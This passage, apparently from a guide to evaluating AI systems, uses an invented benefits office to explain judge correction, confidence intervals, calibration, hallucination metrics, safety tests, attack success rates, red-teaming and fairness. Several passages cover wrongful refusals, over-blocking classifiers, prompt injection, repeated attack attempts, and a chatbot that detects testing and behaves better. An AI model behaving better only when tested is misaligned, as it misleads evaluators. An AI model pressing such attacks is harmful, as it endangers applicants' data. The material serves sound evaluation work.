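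Finally, a judge's verdict can depend on details that should not matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered 25% of majority outcomes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that repeated runs can reverse close decisions even when the model version is fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is zero. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking, so a city choosing between the third- and fourth-placed models could reasonably ignore their order.

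### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the office's judge marks 8% of the chatbot's answers wrong. Caseworkers have checked the judge and found that it catches 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of right ones (its specificity). The 8% therefore includes some right answers and leaves out some wrong ones. The judge's count is:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

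Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chatbot, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The judge's count was twice the true rate. In 1,000 answers, the numbers look like this:

| | Judge marks it wrong | Judge passes it | Total |
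|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Answer is right | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Most of the answers the judge marks wrong are right, because right answers are so common that even a 5% mistake rate on them produces more false alarms than there are real misstatements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to model judges. It estimates the share of right answers instead of wrong ones, so in the paper's terms sensitivity is the judge's 95% accuracy on right answers and specificity is its 80% accuracy on wrong ones, but the result is the same.

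The corrected rate is reliable only if the two accuracy figures are. If the judge's specificity on the office's questions were 93% instead of 95%, the true rate would be 1.4%, within the 2% limit. At 97%, it would be 6.5%. A supplier's figure, measured on somebody else's questions, could easily be off by two points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can vary with the model it grades, even on the same subject. The paper measures judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the bottom of the fraction above, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading one model's answers and only 0.18 when grading another's. Using a single set of accuracy figures for both models can then make the better one appear worse with high apparent confidence. The office should check its judge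 on its own questions and its own chatbot, and repeat the check when the supplier replaces either model.

### From a sample to an interval

The next source of error is the sample. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one scores 0, the average score is the true error rate, p. A wrong answer differs from this average by 1 − p and a right one by p, so the average squared difference, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's error rate and the true one.

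In a large sample, the error rate follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, and 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

with the observed rate in place of p. If the office drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

To plan a test, the office can rearrange the formula to find how many answers it needs to score. For an expected error rate p and a margin d, it needs n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² answers. With an expected error rate of about 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 457 answers. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many, about 1,825. The narrower margin may not be worth the caseworkers' time if the error rate is far from the limit.

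These figures assume that the grading is correct. With a model judge, the uncertainty is larger because dividing by 0.75 increases any error in the observed rate by a third, and because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers, and caseworkers have checked it on 200 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The margin on the observed 8% is 1.7 points, and dividing by 0.75 raises it to 2.2. Including the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity raises it to about 4.5, using the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, without its small-sample adjustments. The corrected rate of 4% could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 8.5%.

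The office would have done better without the judge in this case, since having caseworkers grade 250 randomly drawn answers would have given a margin of about 2.4 points. Having the judge grade a million more answers would help little, because the uncertainty about its accuracy would still leave a margin of 3.9 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the similar point that the variation caused by the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions does not shrink as the test grows, so a large test can look far more precise than it is.

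Nearly all the chatbot's answers are right, so most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Checking the judge on 2,000 right answers instead of 200 would cut the margin to 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right answers and ten wrong ones, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the checking.

### No failures is not a rate of zero

When a test finds no failures, the interval formula gives a margin of zero, as if the chatbot could never make a mistake. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If the office finds no failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

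If 150 answers contained no misstatements, that would be enough to put the misstatement rate below 2%. Rarer and more serious failures take much more testing. To show that the chatbot reveals another applicant's details in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the office would need about 30,000 randomly drawn conversations without a leak. This calculation doesn't apply to red-teaming, because red-team attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use.

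### Clusters, repeated runs and paired comparisons

These formulas all assume that the answers are independent, but in many tests they are not. Suppose the office takes 100 enquiries and writes each one in four ways. If the chatbot tends to get all four versions right or all four wrong, the 400 answers provide little more information than 100 would. At an error rate of 5%, the margin would be about 4.3 points instead of the 2.1 calculated for 400 independent answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought standard methods for this problem from the social sciences to the testing of language models.

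Miller accounts for related questions with a clustered standard error. For every pair of related questions, the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the average and adds the product to the variance. If scores on related questions rise and fall together, the standard error grows; otherwise it stays about the same. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

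A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. The office can ask each question several times and average the scores, which reduces the uncertainty that comes from the chatbot's inconsistency but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions the office happened to draw. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to easy, Miller calculates that asking twice cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and further repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds. The office must average the repeats for each question before calculating the interval, because treating 457 questions asked five times as 2,285 independent answers would make the interval much too narrow. Miller also advises against turning down the temperature just to get steadier scores, since that changes the system under test.

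*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only some of those questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The benefits office needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know how well the system will handle next month's enquiries.

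Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. This method often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates an AI model's inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks. They were more consistent on repeated attempts at the same question in word problems about tables than in logic puzzles, but their results varied more from one question to another.

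When the supplier offers a new version of the chatbot, the office should put the same questions to both versions and compare the results question by question. Suppose the old version gets 25 of 500 questions wrong and the new one 15, a difference of 2 points. Treating these as two separate samples gives a margin of 2.4 points, so the improvement could be luck. But if both versions fail on the same 14 questions, they differ on only 12, of which the old version fails 11 and the new one 1. The standard error of the question-by-question differences then gives a margin of about 1.3 points. This is less than the 2-point difference, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

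Comparing many systems also requires correcting for the number of comparisons. Twenty chatbots make 190 pairs, and even if all were equally good, testing each pair with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about nine or ten "significant" differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and includes this correction.

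### The random audit

A test set shows how the chatbot handles past questions. To learn how it handles live ones, the office needs a random audit, which is a careful check of cases drawn at random, whether or not anyone complained about them. Complaints alone would give a distorted picture because the people who complain differ from those who don't. Reviewing only the answers that the judge marks wrong would miss all the mistakes it passes. Similarly, if staff investigate only the applications that the tool flags as doubtful, they will never learn how many ineligible ones it let through.

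The office uses a random number generator to sample from a complete list of the month's answers. Caseworkers grade the sampled answers under the rules in force on the day, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a second caseworker regrades some of them. If the office skips answers whose records are hard to find, the sample is no longer random.

The judge is still useful for deciding where caseworkers should look. Suppose it marks 800 of 10,000 answers wrong. Caseworkers check random samples of 200 of those and 300 of the 9,200 it passed, and find 80 misstatements in the first sample and 3 in the second. Scaled up, that is 320 and 92 misstatements, or 4.1% of all answers, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. Checking 500 answers drawn at random from the whole list would have given a margin of about 1.7 points. This method needs no assumptions about the judge's sensitivity or specificity,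 because a poor judge would widen the interval without biasing the estimate.

With only three misstatements, the margin is approximate. But even counting only the answers that the judge marked wrong, about 3.2% of all answers contain misstatements, well above the office's limit of 2%. The office therefore restricts the chatbot, as planned.

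## Measuring accuracy, safety and security

The chatbot's misstatement rate counts every mistake equally. That would not work for the office's flagging tool, because its two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Missing an ineligible application costs the city money, while flagging an eligible one can delay somebody's rent.

### Accuracy and base rates

Suppose the tool finds 80% of ineligible applications and wrongly flags 10% of eligible ones. In one month at the invented office, that gives:

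| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Eligible | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

The tool sorts 8,900 of the 10,000 applications correctly, so its accuracy is 89%. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about all 9,000 eligible applicants and score 90%.

Recall, the share of ineligible applications that a tool finds, is 80% for the real tool and zero for the idle one. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 47% for the real tool (800 out of 1,700), so more than half of the people it flags are eligible. The tool flags only a tenth of eligible applicants, but there are nine times as many of them as ineligible ones.

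Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all applications that are ineligible:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of eligible applicants the tool wrongly flags. If a supplier tested this tool on equal numbers of eligible and ineligible applications, it could truthfully advertise a precision of 89%. In a city where only 2% of applications were ineligible, the same tool would have a precision of 14%. A buyer should ask for recall and the false positive rate, then work out the precision for the share of ineligible applications it receives.

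Which metric matters most depends on the decision. A caseworker who opens a flagged file needs to know the precision to judge how suspicious to be. An eligible applicant would care more about the false positive rate, and an auditor looking for overpayments would care more about recall. The office can usually improve some of these figures only by worsening others. For example, if it flagged only the 500 most doubtful applications, it might catch 440 ineligible ones and wrongly flag only 60 eligible ones, but it would miss 560 ineligible applications instead of 200.

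To choose between the two settings, the office can put a cost on each kind of error and compare the totals. Suppose a missed application costs £600. A wrong flag costs £100 if the office counts only staff time, or £300 if it also counts the harm to someone waiting for money.

| Setting | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Monthly cost at £100 per wrong flag | Monthly cost at £300 per wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
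| Never flag | 90% | – | 0% | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| Current | 89% | 47% | 80% | £210,000 | £390,000 |
| Stricter | 94% | 88% | 44% | £342,000 | £354,000 |

If the office counts the harm to applicants, the stricter setting replaces the current one as the cheapest. The £300 figure is a value judgment, and the total doesn't show who bears the cost. Error rates can also differ between groups, which is a question of fairness.

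### Calibration

The tool doesn't only flag applications. It gives each one a probability of being ineligible, and the office flags those at 30% or above. The probabilities are well calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 40% of the applications given a probability of 40% turn out to be ineligible. To check this, evaluators sort cases into bins by stated probability and compare each bin's average with the actual share, in what is known as a reliability table:

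| Stated probability | Applications | Average stated | Actually ineligible | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 7,000 | 3% | 1% | 2 |
| 10% to under 30% | 1,300 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 30% to under 70% | 1,200 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 70% and over | 500 | 80% | 88% | 8 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the table by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

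ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average stated probability − actual share|

Here it is 0.7 × 2 + 0.13 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 + 0.05 × 8, or 5.5 percentage points.

The largest gap, in the third row, leads the office to flag 840 eligible people whom it would leave alone, given its own error costs, if it knew the true probabilities. Missing an ineligible application costs £600 and wrongly flagging an eligible one costs £300, so a flag is worth raising when the probability of ineligibility exceeds 300 / (300 + 600), or one in three. The average predicted probability in the third row is 50%, well above that threshold, but only 30% of those applications are ineligible.

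ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. If the office merged the last two rows, the tool's overconfidence in one would partly cancel its underconfidence in the other, and ECE would fall from 5.5 to 4.7 points without any change to the tool. Very small bins can inflate ECE instead. Suppose a tool gave every application a 10% probability of being ineligible, and 10% of applications were ineligible. With a single bin, its ECE would be zero. With one application per bin, it would be 18 points, because the prediction would be off by 90 points for each ineligible application and by 10 points for each eligible one. Anyone publishing an ECE should therefore publish the table too.

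The tool in the same example is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't tell any two applications apart. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises both poor calibration and failure to tell cases apart, and it needs no bins. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it in an index for models that choose from fixed options. Each question scores 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability the model gives its chosen option and c is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer scores 92 at 60% confidence and 99.5 at 90%. A wrong answer scores 32 at 60% and 9.5 at 90%, so the extra confidence loses more points on a wrong answer than it gains on a right one.

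### Abstention and the "hallucination rate"

A chatbot that doesn't know an answer can say so, which is usually better than guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that gives credit for this. The original version has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A model judge then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting metrics are:

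net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The second formula leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is very different from how often its answers are wrong. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate for that model. The rate applies only to the 42% of questions the model did not get right, so the model answered about 5% of all questions incorrectly.

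The same arithmetic works for other models on the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures marked "about" follow from the published net scores, which are 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
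| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Headlines can easily misreport the hallucination rate as the share of answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy, so Astra must have answered at least 65% of the questions correctly and no more than about a fifth incorrectly.

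The hallucination rate is still useful because it shows what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. An office that sends unanswered questions to staff might prefer Carbon to Fable 5.2, even though Carbon knows less. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Fable 5.2 scores much higher. If a wrong answer did about three times as much harm as a right answer did good, the two models would be roughly level, and Carbon would be ahead if the harm were greater.

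A model can also lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer. One that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Models have since improved enough that it would now rank lower. Models can also guess less often without losing accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found when the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

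These rates don't predict how often the benefits chatbot will misstate a rule, because the benchmark tests recall, while the chatbot can look rules up. The office could run its own version by adding questions that its rulebook doesn't answer and counting how often the chatbot makes up a rule.

### Robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs change. Evaluators measure it as the loss of performance under a specified change, such as misspelled words or blurred scans. The office might take 500 test questions and rewrite them the way people type on a phone, with abbreviations and no punctuation. If the misstatement rate rose from 4% to 7%, the loss would be 3 percentage points. That result wouldn't show how the chatbot handles questions in another language, so a supplier that calls its system "robust" should say which changes it is robust to.

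An average can hide inconsistency. Suppose the office writes each question in four ways and the chatbot gets 4% of the answers wrong in each version. The errors affect 4% of questions if the same ones fail every time, but 16% if no question fails more than once. In the second case, whether an applicant gets the right answer depends more on how she words her question. The office should report both the average and the share of questions with at least one failure.

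Some changes to a question should change the answer. "I have a lodger" and "I had a lodger until March" differ by only a few words, but different rules may apply, and a chatbot that gave both people the same answer would look stable only because it had missed the difference. One test in the Artificial Analysis index covers both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't, by negating the question and by moving or rewording the options. A model scores zero on a question if its preferred answer is inconsistent across the different forms. Otherwise, it loses marks as its confidence shifts. For example, on a two-option question, a model whose confidence moved between 90% and 70% would score 0.6 out of 1. A model that was consistently wrong could still get full marks, so a robustness score needs to be read alongside an accuracy score.

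### Safety test sets and wrongful refusals

Random samples contain few questions in which a bad answer could hurt someone, so safety evaluators start from a list of hazards and write test cases for each. At the benefits office, the hazards might include:

- an applicant who says she has no food for her children
- an applicant who hints at suicide
- a man who asks for his former partner's new address
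- a woman who needs to keep her address from a violent husband on a joint claim.

For each hazard, the office writes direct requests, indirect requests and conversations in which the danger appears only after several messages. These tests can't show how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, but they show which hazards it handles badly, unless it detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

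Failures also differ in severity. Suppose one version of the chatbot omits the food bank in 10 conversations, while another omits it in 2 and reveals an address to a violent man in 1. The second version has fewer failures, 3 against 10. But if the office gives omitting the food bank a weight of 1 and revealing an address a weight of 50, the first version is better, with a score of 10 against 52. The most serious hazards should probably have their own limit, like the minimum for each characteristic, with weights used only for the rest.

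A chatbot could pass all these tests by refusing to talk about anything upsetting, but it would then be no help to the woman hiding from her husband. The test set therefore also needs harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and the office should report both how often the chatbot gives harmful answers to dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why both measurements are necessary. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model before release. When tested as an agent without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Reporting only one of these results would have made the model look either very helpful or far too compliant.

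The card also shows why separate results for each hazard are useful. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. For a benefits office worried about people looking for former partners, the surveillance result matters most, and an overall average could have hidden it.

Developers often add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Because dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks one. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It would block about 5,000 harmless conversations, so only about 2% of its blocks would be right. That error rate may be acceptable for stopping a serious cyberattack, but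 not for stopping a rude reply about housing benefit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable's cyber classifiers will continue to block some benign uses out of caution, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

### Attack success rates

Safety tests mostly use requests an ordinary user might make, while security tests assume an attacker who looks for weak points and tries again after each failure. The usual security metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves a stated goal, such as getting the chatbot to reveal another applicant's details.

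A low rate per attempt can be misleading. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance of having succeeded after one try, 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred. A person could make a hundred attempts in an evening, and a program could make them in minutes. Locking an account after five suspicious messages would limit the chance to about 5% per account, but an attacker who could open new accounts could keep trying.

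The formula can also overstate the danger, because attempts are often not independent. Suppose the office tests 100 attacks, and one works every time while the other 99 never work. The average success rate is again 1%, but any of those 99 would still fail after a hundred tries. But real attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed than their first. Evaluators should therefore repeat the attacks and report the share of goals reached after one, ten and a hundred attempts, instead of extrapolating from a single try.

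These figures would be more useful to a buyer than a comparison between models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in its card. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page or an uploaded letter. The comparison is a reason to prefer the newer model, but the benefits office can't learn from it how many attempts an attacker would need.

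An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Someone who can only type into the chat window has fewer options than someone who has seen the chatbot's hidden instructions or can alter the documents it consults. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy, open for comment until 18 December, that sorts attacks by criteria including the stage of a system's life at which they occur and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as answering questions. A shared vocabulary should make it easier to see when two suppliers' success rates come from different kinds of attack. If the office later lets the chatbot change an applicant's bank details, it will need to test again, because attackers could then try to redirect somebody's payments.

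### What red-teaming can show

One reproducible attack by a red team proves that a system has a flaw, whatever the average success rate, and gives the supplier something to fix. Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the red team may have run out of time or missed an idea that someone else will have later.

Anthropic's wording reflects this limit. In its system cards for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, it reports that it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way around a model's safeguards, rather than claiming that none exists. For both models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin despite finding no such evidence.

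Such a result deserves more weight if people searched hard for flaws. A report should state how many red-teamers took part, what skills and access they had, and how long they worked. The office could also plant a few known flaws in a test copy of the chatbot and see how many the team finds. If the team misses most of them, its failure to find other flaws is only weak evidence that there are none.

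Two teams searching separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If its 8 flaws are also 40% of all flaws, there are 20 in total, six more than the 14 the teams found between them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

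After a fix, the red team should try variations on the original attack, because the supplier may have blocked only the exact wording. The office can also limit what a successful attack could achieve. If the chatbot can open only the logged-in applicant's file, an attacker who takes complete control of the conversation still can't use it to read anyone else's file. Testing that restriction is much easier than testing every sentence an attacker might type.

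## Measuring fairness and privacy

The office's flagging tool wrongly flags 900 of 9,000 eligible applicants, a false positive rate of 10%. That average could combine a rate of 8% among 8,000 people with at most one job and 26% among 1,000 with several. To find out, the office would have to calculate the rate for each group separately, a method known as disaggregated evaluation.

### Results for each group

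*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) calls the method conceptually simple but says the results depend on evaluators' choices. Some choices also affect the people whose data the evaluators use. Evaluators first choose which groups to compare. NIST suggests race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region. The office should add any group its caseworkers have reason to worry about, such as people with several jobs, whose declared income is more likely to differ from employers' records.

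Auditing narrow groups reveals more than auditing broad ones, but each group contains fewer people. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so an audit of 1,200 eligible applicants would include about 20 people from each. If the tool wrongly flagged 5 of 25 people in a group, the estimated rate would be 20% with a margin of about 16 percentage points. With 400 people and the same rate, the margin would be about 4 points. Testing 60 groups would also produce about three false alarms at the usual 5% significance level.

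The office can sample more people from small groups, combine several months of data or use a statistical model. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a regression method that gives reliable estimates even for some groups with fewer than 25 observations. In general, a regression can use results for all older applicants and all Somali applicants to estimate the rate for older Somali applicants. The estimate will be wrong if being both older and Somali causes a problem that neither causes alone, so evaluators need to check how well the regression fits the data.

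Many offices don't record ethnicity or disability. The benefits office could send a voluntary questionnaire to a random sample of applicants, although those who reply may differ from those who don't. Guessing group membership from names or addresses is cheaper but usually makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have false positive rates of 8% and 20%, and the guesses are right for 80% of each group. The measured rates would be 10.4% and 17.6%, so the 12-point gap would look like about 7 points. If the guesses were wrong more often for flagged people, the measured gap could be either too small or too large.

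### Three definitions of fairness

Once the office has results for each group, it has to decide which results should be equal across groups. There are three common answers. In the formulas below, P(x | y) means the share of y that are x, and A and B are two groups.

- Demographic parity means that the tool flags the same share of each group: P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).
- Equal error rates means that the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups: P(flagged | eligible, A) = P(flagged | eligible, B), and P(not flagged | ineligible, A) = P(not flagged | ineligible, B).
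- Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups: P(ineligible | flagged, A) = P(ineligible | flagged, B).

Suppose the city receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts, Northside and Riverside. In Northside, 10% of the applications are ineligible, and in Riverside, 20% are. The tool has 80% recall and 50% precision in both districts.

| | Northside | Riverside |
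|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applications | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 160 |
| Share of all applications flagged | 16% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 80 / 900 = 8.9% | 160 / 800 = 20% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, but an eligible applicant in Riverside is more than twice as likely as one in Northside to have her payment held up by mistake.

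### Why the definitions conflict

No adjustment to the tool can fully satisfy both of them unless the districts' true rates become equal or the tool stops making wrong flags. To see why, take n applications, of which a share p are ineligible. The tool correctly flags p × recall × n of them. If its precision is PPV (positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × n eligible applications gives:

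FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × recall

If precision and recall are the same in both groups, only p / (1 − p) can differ. That ratio is 0.11 in Northside and 0.25 in Riverside, so Riverside's false positive rate must be 2.25 times as high. Chouldechova used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to show that two groups can't have both equal precision and equal error rates when their true rates differ.

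Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. The share of a group that the tool flags is FPR + p × (recall − FPR), where FPR is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different values of p, their shares can match only if recall equals FPR. Such a tool flags eligible and ineligible people equally often, so its flags give no information about who is eligible.

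Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for tools that give probabilities. They considered three conditions: the probabilities are calibrated within each group, eligible people get the same average score in both groups, and ineligible people also get the same average score in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its true rate, p. If eligible people score x on average and ineligible people y, then px + (1 − p)y = p. When p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, which requires perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the true rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

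Both papers were partly a response to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal precision for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and recall were equal for both groups, that difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, largely because COMPAS also had a higher recall for Black defendants.

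### Choosing between the definitions

People tend to favour the measure that counts the mistakes they would be harmed by or held responsible for. For defendants who won't reoffend and for eligible applicants, that is the false positive rate. Suppliers and decision-makers often prefer equal precision or calibration, and Kleinberg and colleagues point to a better reason for this than self-interest. If a score of 40% meant different things for two groups, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

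One way to choose a measure is to ask how mistakes affect people. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label brings a fixed extra penalty, the average penalty for people who don't reoffend differs between groups by that extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a wrong flag delays payment by 21 days, eligible applicants wait an average of 1.9 extra days in Northside and 4.2 in Riverside. This is a good reason for the benefits office to give most weight to the false positive rate. If it used a similar tool to find people missing out on a benefit, recall would matter more, because the people it overlooked would lose money.

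A second response is to question the recorded outcome. Suppose 20% of applications in each district were ineligible, but staff checked every file in Riverside and a random half of those in Northside. The records would show ineligibility rates of 20% and 10%, and the formula would treat a difference in checking as a difference between applicants. COMPAS has a related weakness, since its developers can observe arrests but not crimes. A random audit, equally thorough in both districts, would show whether the true rates differ.

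The office can also act outside the model by continuing to pay applicants while staff review their flags. A wrong flag would then no longer delay anyone's rent, though the office might have to recover some overpayments. If better evidence from payroll records raised precision to 90% in both districts without changing recall, the false positive rates would fall to 1.0% and 2.2%. Riverside's rate would still be 2.25 times the other district's, but the gap would shrink from 11 percentage points to about 1.

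### Changing only the name

Comparing groups directly can be misleading for a chatbot, because it produces answers rather than flags and its users ask different questions. Evaluators often use paired tests instead. They send the same request twice, changing only a name or another sign of group membership, and compare the answers. The design comes from labour economists, who sent employers fictitious CVs that differed only in the applicant's name.

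*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports one of the largest such tests of language models. For each of about 6,000 real US job adverts, the researchers created four pairs of applicants who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Fourteen models each assessed the applicants in all 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

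Only pairs in which the model chose one applicant and not the other affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs, larger than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven significantly favoured Black names even after a correction for multiple comparisons, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only older model in the comparison.

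Other audits have produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several, including one in which advice was least favourable to Black women and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the way auditors ask the question explains such conflicts. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, which rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at a time. None of 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

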